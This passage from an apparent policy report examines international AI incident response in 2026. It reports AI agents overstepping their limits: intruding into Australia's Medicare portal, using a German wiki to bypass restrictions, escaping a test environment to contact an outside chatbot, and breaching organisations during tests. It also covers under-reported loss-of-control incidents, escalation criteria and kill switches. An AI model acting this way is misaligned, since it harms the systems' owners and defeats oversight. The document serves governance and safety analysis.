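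OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, at 2.42 in the morning. That was 83 days after the intrusion. (It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, so a count that mixes the two calendars gives 84.)

The email went to Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it that day. Staff found it at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed on 15 September that the website had a flaw. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

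Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

The delay had several causes, and no single remedy would have removed them all. For up to 54 days, neither OpenAI nor Australia knew about the intrusion. Legal deadlines for reporting an incident usually start when a company learns of it, so they would not have helped during that time. Governments would also have had no information to share through a channel like the one Washington announced with Beijing in September. OpenAI then knew about the intrusion for at least another 29 days before Australia did. A rule like the WHO's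 24-hour deadline would have shortened this stage the most.

The last nine days of delay arose in Australia. OpenAI sent its message to a mailbox for tips from strangers, even though the message mattered because it came from OpenAI. A named contact in Canberra would probably have saved several days. Services Australia would still have had to check the claim, though its staff began fixing the website before they had finished checking.

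Only Services Australia could repair the site, and for 83 days it did not know that it needed to. Anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have exploited it. OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by restricting the agent, but by the time it discovered what had happened, the only useful thing it could do was tell Australia.

OpenAI also had some control over when the public heard. The documents show that government staff worried the company would announce the breach before they were ready. The government waited five days after the prime minister's office learned of the breach before telling the public. In January 2020, China's authorities had a similar interest in deciding when and how the world heard about an outbreak on their territory, but in the OpenAI case a foreign company also held the evidence.

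### The incidents that outsiders had to find

By June, OpenAI agents were also leaving thousands of messages on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German website for software developers. Its administrator was deleting the pages by 19 June, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The public found out on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts they had recovered from the site's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

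OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others. It classed the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developers did not intend. Companies have long-established practices for reporting break-ins but few for reporting misalignment. This distinction is a poor basis for deciding what to tell other countries, since the same agents may be responsible for both kinds of incident. OpenAI has since concluded that misaligned behaviour also drove the Hugging Face intrusion.

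On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations of unexpected activity by its models and was still notifying others as its review continued. Governments, universities and public agencies run some of the websites involved. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* adds that OpenAI generally withholds the names of organisations that need protection and lets them decide whether to go public. Some had asked not to be named, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява*, which relays a BBC report. Withholding names is a reasonable courtesy to the victim of a break-in, but it also means that each government learns about its own case and only OpenAI can see how many there are.

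Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that week that similar incidents had happened earlier without anyone making them public. California's attorney general later offered some support for this in a lawsuit the state filed against OpenAI on 16 November. It alleged that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The complaint also said that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

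No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent in a test does not mean the agent attacked anyone. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. But if the numbers are roughly right, about two-thirds of the incidents were still private in November. A US state with subpoena power had trouble getting the details, and a foreign government would have less leverage.

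The complaint also describes a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. People outside the company could not have stopped the run because they didn't know it was happening.

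Other developers have made similar admissions. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, with the first breach in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during tests in May. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian-language report from the time of the Medicare announcement, counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such an intrusion in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

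### The delays compared

| Case | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack (11 July) to Hugging Face's public notice (16 July) | 5 |
| Hugging Face | Attack to OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible (20 July) | 9 |
| Hugging Face | Attack to OpenAI's public statement (21 July) | 10 |
| Medicare | Intrusion (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (by 12 August) | Up to 54 |
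| Medicare | Internal record to OpenAI's email (10 September) | At least 29 |
| Medicare | Intrusion to OpenAI's email | 83 |
| Medicare | Intrusion to the prime minister's office hearing of it (19 September) | 92 |
| Medicare | Intrusion to public announcement (24 September) | 97 |
| German wiki | Agents active (by 19 June) to the researchers' report (4 September) | At least 77 |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest breach (April) to disclosure (30 July) | 91–120 |
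| Google's tests | Breaches (May) to public reports (by 24 September) | No more than 146 |

Word spread fastest in the Hugging Face case, where the victim noticed a serious break-in and investigated. An AI company with its own security team is better placed to do that than a statistics website or the administrator of an old wiki. The attack was also the most severe that OpenAI has identified from its models, so it was easier to notice. There are too few cases to say how much each of these factors mattered. The table probably makes warnings look faster than they are, because an undisclosed incident has no delay to measure.

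### Outages in November

In each of these cases, someone eventually established that an AI agent was responsible. A series of computer failures in November 2026 raised the harder question of whether AI was involved at all.

Microsoft's email, Teams and Copilot services failed for about 24 hours from 12 November (the Associated Press puts the start a day earlier). CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the failure began in North America and reached 74 countries and territories, according to Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints. Hospitals and transit services in Canada lost email, and the outage also affected the Japanese government's information systems, Australia's spy agency and its federal police. A British trade union said the outage was having a "serious impact" on health care. Other failures followed within days, mostly in the United States.

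| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email and workplace services | A hidden defect, which Microsoft traced in part to a network fix it had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped US flights from taking off for more than four hours | A routine router replacement that overloaded the system |
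| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's payments, with delays at other US banks | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that attackers had caused them, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also told a congressional committee that there was no indication of a link. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' software patching was at times "creating short-term disruption", and Clayton blamed patching for the NSA's outage. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites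 use, and Clayton told Fox News that some systems had not come back up properly after the repairs. HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports his remarks and Microsoft's denial that AI or agents had caused its outage.

These statements can all be true. The failures could be separate, with no attacker behind them, and still share a background cause if AI tools are finding flaws faster than engineers can test the repairs. One patch might then break a bank's system and another an agency's.

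### How good is the case for hurried patching?

*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in its software in one month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Anne Neuberger, a venture capitalist and former White House cyber security official, said AI lets companies find ten times as many flaws and that patching at this scale can cause problems.

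This explains how outages could become more common, but it does not show that these had that cause. An official tied a particular failure to a particular round of patching only in the NSA's case. Microsoft's fix dated from the summer, which does not fit a last-minute rush in November, although a defect in a hasty repair can go unnoticed for months. The aviation authority was replacing a router. Bankers said they were rushing to install patches, but they were describing their work after the outage.

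A power failure at a Google data centre in London had disrupted banking apps on 20 October, including Revolut's card payments across Europe, with no obvious link to patches or AI. Large computer systems fail often, and people who have just lived through one outage pay more attention to the next. CityNews suggests that the failures may not have come "at once". Hurried patching probably caused the NSA's outage and may have contributed to one or two others, but the published evidence does not support a single explanation for all of them.

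Even if it did, the outages would be awkward to classify. AI tools would have found the flaws, people would have written and installed the patches, and some patches would have broken something. No AI system would have acted against its instructions. A government that defined an AI emergency as one in which AI caused the harm could argue for weeks about whether the outages counted.

### What an official could have known in the first days

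In November, officials faced something close to the AI emergency Truby imagines, in which failing card payments look like an ordinary outage. Suppose a minister in Tokyo learns on 13 November that the government's systems are down, and by the next morning American flights have stopped too. The cause could be a bug, a hostile state, or an agent that has escaped from a laboratory, and the minister could not tell which from the outages alone.

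The minister could ask Microsoft, which had the records and was the only party that could repair the service. Microsoft ruled out an attack early and later named a specific defect. Identifying a defect and ending the outage by fixing it is much better evidence than a bare denial. Microsoft's position also helps explain why the failure lasted a day rather than months. It had both the information and the means to stop the harm, so it could act before the affected governments agreed on anything or even understood the cause. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the information but Services Australia had the server.

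An escaped agent would be much harder to rule out, because the evidence might be at a different company from the one whose systems had failed. Microsoft could have searched its own records and found only an intruder it could not identify, as Hugging Face did. The minister would then have to ask every large AI developer, most of them abroad, whether one of its agents had escaped. A developer might say no in good faith and be wrong, as OpenAI would have been on 16 July.

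A real attack can also go unnoticed among ordinary failures. While officials were reassuring the public about the November outages, the Associated Press learned from a person familiar with the matter that someone had breached an unclassified computer system at the CIA. A government that treated every failure that week as the start of an AI emergency would have been wrong nearly every time, but it would have missed the breach if it had accepted that none of them was a cyberattack.

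## What has been set up or proposed for an international AI emergency?

By the end of November 2026, governments had made some arrangements for noticing AI incidents but very few for declaring an emergency, acting on it or paying for the response. No international official had the formal power to declare an AI emergency, and no worldwide body could order a company to shut down a model. None of these arrangements includes an emergency fund, so the table has no column for funding.

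| Arrangement | Notice | Declare | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Each government would alert the other | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers report to regulators within days | No | Developers plan safeguards for their own models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers report imminent danger within 24 hours | No | Developers plan safeguards for their own models |
| China's emergency guidelines | Companies monitor their own services | Four levels of severity, for use inside China | Companies follow planned steps |
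| International network of AI institutes | Members test models together | No | No formal role in a crisis |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Scientists and governments discuss risks | No | No |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An incident channel is a standing line of communication through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed one to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

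Five days later, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced the channel along with a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

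In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave no start date and did not describe how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

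Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. On 20 November Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody said what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, but VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, did not find this in any of the written statements released after the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same week the United States further limited China's access to advanced chips and Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous".

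By late November, the channel had a stated purpose and two senior officials behind it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* names them as Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng. Neither government had published a list of triggers or said which office would answer an emergency call, and there were no public reports of the channel being used.

The choice of trigger would strongly affect which incidents required a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a break-in like the one at Medicare happened in China, it would require a call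 under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records.

The strongest objection to the channel is that neither side can verify what the other says over it. Suppose an agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese power utility, and Beijing sees an attack coming from American servers. Beijing calls Washington, which asks the developers. They all deny responsibility in good faith because none has yet found the incident in its records, and Beijing has to decide whether to believe a rival's denial. If Washington does know the cause, it may hesitate to say so, because a full account would reveal both that an American laboratory lost control of a model and which Chinese defences failed. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but that its lifespan would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive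 information.

Those problems limit the channel but don't make it useless. Bessent's stated aim is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and a quick admission that an attack was accidental might stop the other side from retaliating, particularly if it came before the victim complained. The channel seems better suited to preventing a wrong response to an incident than to preventing the incident. It also leaves out every other country. If the Medicare breach had happened after the channel opened, nothing in the agreement would have required either government to tell Australia.

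### Deadlines for companies

Triolo also pointed out that a government can only pass on what it knows, so both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and its reporting duties come from individual states. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the state rules with those in Europe and China.

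| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | An imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

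The EU code of practice dates from July 2025 and covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding obligations on these developers. They can use the code to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show it in some other way. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because a company that fears a lawsuit may take longer to confirm that an incident was serious before reporting it.

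If Australia had applied a similar five-day deadline to the Medicare breach, counted from when OpenAI's security team recorded the intrusion (12 August at the latest), the company would have had to report it by 17 August. It wrote on 10 September, 24 days later.

These deadlines apply to companies reporting to a regulator, whereas the health regulations require governments to notify an international organisation. A report that reaches regulators in Brussels or Sacramento within two days may still take weeks to reach the country where the harm occurred, and no treaty sets a deadline for passing it on.

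China has its own reporting requirements for AI companies, and in September 2025 it issued emergency guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and set out steps from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues find that the Chinese rules mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. Still, if China requires incident reports and the United States does not, American officials may have less to say over the channel about their own companies than Chinese officials have about theirs.

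Elsewhere, there are often no national reporting systems to connect. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. It found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and in joint exercises between countries. The review would miss any secret arrangements, but these would be of little use to a foreign company that needs to know whom to contact.

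### What the AI institutes and the UN can do

Several governments have founded AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institutes belong to an international network that works on testing methods and runs joint tests. Some also have agreements with leading developers that give them access to models that other public bodies lack. But for now the institutes mostly do research, monitor risks and advise. In a Chatham House study, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal duties in a crisis, more money and staff who work close to political leaders.

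The study also proposes that the network host rapid-response teams to help diagnose an incident and coordinate the response across borders. The WHO often sends similar teams to outbreaks, and many countries have computer emergency teams. Wilkinson and colleagues think it would be easiest to start with allies that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States).

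A team from allied institutes is probably what is feasible, but it would leave out China, one of the two countries where a dangerous model is most likely to originate. If the model came from a developer in Hangzhou, the team could examine an affected hospital in London but might have no access to the developer. Even within the alliance, an institute can explain what a model is doing, but someone with legal authority has to make the company stop it.

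The UN has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Wilkinson and colleagues say the UN generally cannot override its member states on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up. They suggest that the dialogue could host informal talks on draft agreements, the office could write procedures for cross-border incidents, and the panel could examine afterwards what went wrong. These jobs belong before or after an emergency, because talks that need everyone's consent are too slow during one.

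An organisation can sometimes extend its own procedures without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the main economies, already has crisis arrangements, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that it could apply them to a financial shock caused by AI. The board would deal with the banks and markets that its members supervise, but someone else would have to control the model.

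### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond one country's regulators. An assessor works through them in order, like a flowchart, and reaches one of three results: "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries need information or help, and "discard" if it needs no international response. The final column shows how the criteria apply to the Grok chatbot's sexualised images of real people, one of the ten cases on which the team tried them.

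| Criterion | Question | Effect of the answer | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Discard if not | Yes |
| 2 | Do existing rules exclude the case, for example as military use? | Discard if so | No |
| 3 | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy the model out of the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control? | Escalate at once if so | No |
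| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together | Yes, thousands of users exploited the same ability |
| 5 | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 out of 5)? | If severe, escalate provided that criterion 6 is also met | 2 or 3 for one image, 4 or 5 for all of them |
| 6 | Does containing it require international coordination? | Escalate if the harm is severe, otherwise alert | Yes |
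| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | At least an alert | Not needed for the result |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries? | Alert | Not needed for the result |

Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that the third criterion comes before any question about harm because the time to act may be short and no single party can see the whole chain of events.

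Five of the ten cases ended in "escalate", two in "alert" and three in "discard". The framework worked most reliably on sudden, serious events in which AI's role was clear, such as a spying campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude against infrastructure in several countries.

Gomez and colleagues rate the Grok images at level 4 or 5 when counted together, but when they used the numerical descriptions attached to each level, the case reached only level 3, in several categories of harm at once. The scale has no rule for adding categories together and no good measure of distress or loss of dignity. An assessor who applied it strictly would have stopped at an alert, so two governments could use the same flowchart on the same facts and disagree about whether to escalate.

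Criterion 1 causes a different problem in the first days of an emergency, when the cause may still be unknown. One of the three discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The November outages would also have been discarded. The framework allows for different levels of confidence about the cause, but it would be safer to treat a serious case with an unknown cause as an "alert" until someone can rule AI out. That would produce more false alarms, but an alert only involves sharing information and requires much less than a full international response.

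The result also depends on what the assessor knows at the time. The Hugging Face breach, which happened after the team had tested its framework, would probably have met criterion 3 because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But on 16 July neither company yet knew whose agents they were.

### What the tests found wrong with existing rules

Gomez and colleagues conclude that a reporting system needs someone to hold the relevant data, everyone to agree on what counts as an incident and how to measure its harm, and finally a good trigger. Existing laws fall short on all three.

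The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. Under the Californian law, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The main exception is that a company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no harm has occurred. SB 53 also uses the phrase "a single incident", so it provides no way to count thousands of small harms together.

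Other thresholds are hard to apply. The EU law covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer who finds an odd pattern in a model's records has no quick way to tell whether such a breach has occurred. European financial rules are more specific. Their thresholds for a major computer failure include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000. Firms must also group failures that have the same cause. Banks know how many clients they have, but an AI developer may not know how many people its model has harmed through someone else's product.

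Some harms are ongoing and have no clear start. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If a harm like this always meets the test for escalation, the emergency is permanent, but if it never does, the framework misses one of the largest harms. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating it as banks treat fraud. Officials would accept that some harm is always present, set a tolerance and escalate when the rate rises above it. They would first need a reliable baseline, and only the companies have the data to calculate one.

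The strongest objection to the framework is that, for most kinds of AI incident, the developer sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues take this as an argument for mandatory reporting. Without such a duty, assessors will often have nothing to assess, however careful their flowchart is. The team adds that ten cases are too few to cover every kind of risk and that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

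### Could someone declare an AI emergency?

The health regulations require states to notify the WHO and give one official the power to declare an emergency. Proposals for AI have borrowed mainly from the notification duty, as Gomez and colleagues did for their third criterion. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses the regulations as an example of how a fixed deadline for passing on a warning can ensure that everyone has the same information. It also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose standard terms for classifying nuclear events let officials in different countries understand a report without first arguing about its meaning.

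A full counterpart to the PHEIC would need more than this. States would have to agree on a list of events to report, a body to receive the reports, a group of experts to advise and an official who could decide without a vote. The declaration would also need consequences. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. These would let officials demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation and open international lines of communication, under the supervision of courts and legislatures. An international declaration that triggered these powers would do more than the WHO's, which leads only to advice.

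It would also make a false alarm more harmful. If an official had declared an AI emergency during the November outages and several countries had restricted AI services in response, hospitals that relied on those services would have lost them for no reason. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. The WHO's experience after the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 suggests that an official accused of overreacting may wait too long the next time. An intermediate alert level, which some members of the COVID-19 committee wanted, would help. It could mean that governments should check their systems and share what they know, without yet restricting anything.

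The more serious obstacle is that the most important countries would probably refuse to join. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his administration has already rejected changes to the health regulations, objecting to WHO powers that the changes did not grant. A declaration by other countries could still warn the public and trigger their own emergency powers, but it could not oblige an American or Chinese company to hand over its records unless the company did business in those countries and wanted to keep doing so.

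### Agreements drafted in advance

Because negotiation is slow, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend writing agreements before a crisis so they are ready to use. Their example comes from the protection of the ozone layer. The United States led work on an amendment to phase down (reduce but not end) the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, and a full draft existed years before governments were ready to accept it. Once they were ready, in 2016, they could adopt it relatively quickly as the Kigali Amendment.

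A draft of this kind would settle the purpose, the main obligations and the wording. It would come in separate parts, so governments could use only the ones that fitted the emergency. It would rely as far as possible on bodies that already enforce other agreements. It could also include red lines, meaning risks that governments had agreed in advance were unacceptable. If someone crossed one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, agreed procedures would begin without further negotiation.

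The swap lines give some support to this idea. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve could open lines with Japan, Britain and Canada within three days partly because it had a contract to copy. But the contract worked because the Federal Reserve also had the dollars and wanted to lend them. Governments adopted the Kigali draft only when they wanted it, years after it was written. The draft also amended a treaty that already had members, meetings and ways of dealing with states that broke the rules, and there is no such treaty for AI.

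Verification is the hardest part to draft. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models and training methods, and that the United States has no incentive to limit its industry through an international agreement when it could regulate at home. They propose leaving enforcement, the division of costs and limits on sovereignty until later. That would make a draft easier to write, but governments would disagree about these questions in an emergency, when they would have the least time to settle them. Pre-drafted text seems most useful for smaller matters, such as what information a warning must contain and who may see it.

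### Hotlines between experts and companies

Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend hotlines for heads of government, like the one set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They propose that technical experts in different countries keep in regular contact, because experts working outside ordinary diplomacy helped to contain WannaCry. Companies, including energy and telecommunications firms that an AI failure elsewhere could harm, would have emergency contacts in government and at other companies.

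The Medicare breach, in which OpenAI's warning went to a public mailbox, is a strong argument for such contacts. Exchanging names and telephone numbers takes little effort, and people who have already met are more likely to recognise an unusual message as important.

Secrecy is the main difficulty, because a company that reports an incident may reveal how its models work to a competitor or give a regulator evidence against it. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that conditions for cooperation between AI companies are currently highly unfavourable. They suggest that companies start by sharing information that carries no commercial or national security risk, and use anonymous or combined reports for the rest. Such reports would help regulators see trends over a year, but they would not help a government that urgently needs to know which company's agent is inside its tax system, because an anonymous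 report does not identify the company.

### Planning who would act

Mengesha and colleagues start with the responses available to governments rather than with warnings. They list 65 capabilities, each defined as something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing a model already in public use. They then imagine crises of four kinds: loss of control, biological attacks, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. For each crisis, assessors ask whether a capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much damage it might do to others.

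The team judged that in most cases the government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared. The gap was wider for loss of control than for biological or cyber attacks, where existing agencies could handle part of the response. The response to the worst loss-of-control scenario needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had assessed. None of the 12 had a substitute, so the lack of any one could make the response fail.

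The team's results suggest that coordination is useful in nearly every emergency but rarely enough to end one. International joint action ranked near the top under almost every strategy for choosing what to prepare first. But when the team counted only measures that could stop a crisis, containing a deployed model ranked first and was decisive in 32% of scenarios. Bringing institutions together, which had also ranked near the top, was decisive in only 4%.

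Mengesha and colleagues stress that their evidence is thin. They assessed only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and their own team gave the ratings instead of a panel of experts. A larger study could produce quite different percentages. Even so, the method gives officials a list of things they cannot yet do.

Mengesha's paper on the coordination gap proposes connecting such plans through a registry of scenarios kept by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A cloud company might state, for example, that it would suspend an account within an hour of a developer proving that an escaped model was running on it. The registry could then show that the developer had assumed ten minutes, or that two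 agencies each expected the other to take charge.

Companies have reasons to resist making precise promises, since these limit their freedom later and vagueness helps them negotiate with regulators and rivals. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power, and keeping the plans confidential. Confidentiality would reassure the companies and keep attackers from studying the plans, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the promises were realistic. Regular exercises could test that if the companies took part.

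Wilkinson and colleagues also want developers to build in ways to stop a model. A "circuit breaker" would block certain outputs, such as the answer to a problem that had kept someone from making a weapon, and a "kill switch" would pause or shut down the whole system. Both work only while the developer controls the copy causing the harm.

### Who would pay

Financial proposals are the least developed. Wilkinson and colleagues want the AI institutes to take on wider duties and say governments must fund this work. They also recommend regional crisis centres and shared laboratories for investigating incidents, so that poorer countries would not have to build their own. These centres and laboratories would need funding before an emergency, and they would not compensate countries for harm suffered during one.

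Mengesha suggests one source of money that does not depend on donors. Companies that file response plans could post a bond or buy insurance, and would lose the money if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. This would give companies a reason to follow their plans, but a company could follow its plan perfectly and still cause an expensive emergency. Most developers also could not afford a bond large enough to cover an emergency on the scale of WannaCry, which caused about $8 billion in damage. Currently, the victims of an international AI emergency would pay for the damage first, as WannaCry's victims did in 2017, and would then have to find someone to sue.

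## Which AI emergencies could one government or company stop alone?

Whether one government or company could stop an AI emergency alone depends on what has to change to end the harm. That might be a program on one company's servers, a file that thousands of people have copied, faulty code in millions of computers, or a government's belief about who attacked it.

| Emergency | Who holds the remedy | Is one actor enough? | If that actor declines |
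|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful agent on its developer's own servers | The developer | Yes, once it notices | Its home government can try to compel it |
| A stolen or openly released model used for attacks in many countries | Nobody can recall the model; each target can improve its defences | Only before the model gets out | Attackers keep the model |
| A flood of newly found software flaws | Whoever maintains the software, and everyone who runs it | One company can find flaws for many, but not install the repairs | Defenders search with weaker tools |
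| An AI-caused event that another state may take for an attack | The state where the AI came from and the state it hit | The victim can hold back alone, at a risk | Retaliation becomes more likely |
| A danger that calls for all leading developers to pause | Every leading developer, or the governments over them | Only for as long as its lead lasts | The others have less reason to pause |

### A harmful agent on its developer's own servers

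If an AI agent is breaking into other people's systems from its developer's computers, the developer can end the program and cancel any stolen passwords without another country's agreement. The hard part is noticing the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare site. If the agent copies itself to rented computers, the developer can no longer stop it alone, because the cloud company has to act.

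A developer might notice the problem and still refuse to act, perhaps because it doubts the danger. Then only a government with authority over the company can force it to, and for most countries that is a foreign government. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Europe's strongest developer is Mistral, in France, and its models lag behind American ones. If an American company's AI agent were attacking a hospital in Portugal, the Portuguese government could ask Washington to intervene but could not switch the agent off.

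In June 2026 Washington showed how quickly it can make a company withdraw a model, although it was acting on a different worry.

### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

In April Anthropic began a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company shared it through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use it to repair their own systems. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

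Three days later, on a Friday at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence, and this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, confirms the order and its scope. Bloomberg, which obtained the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

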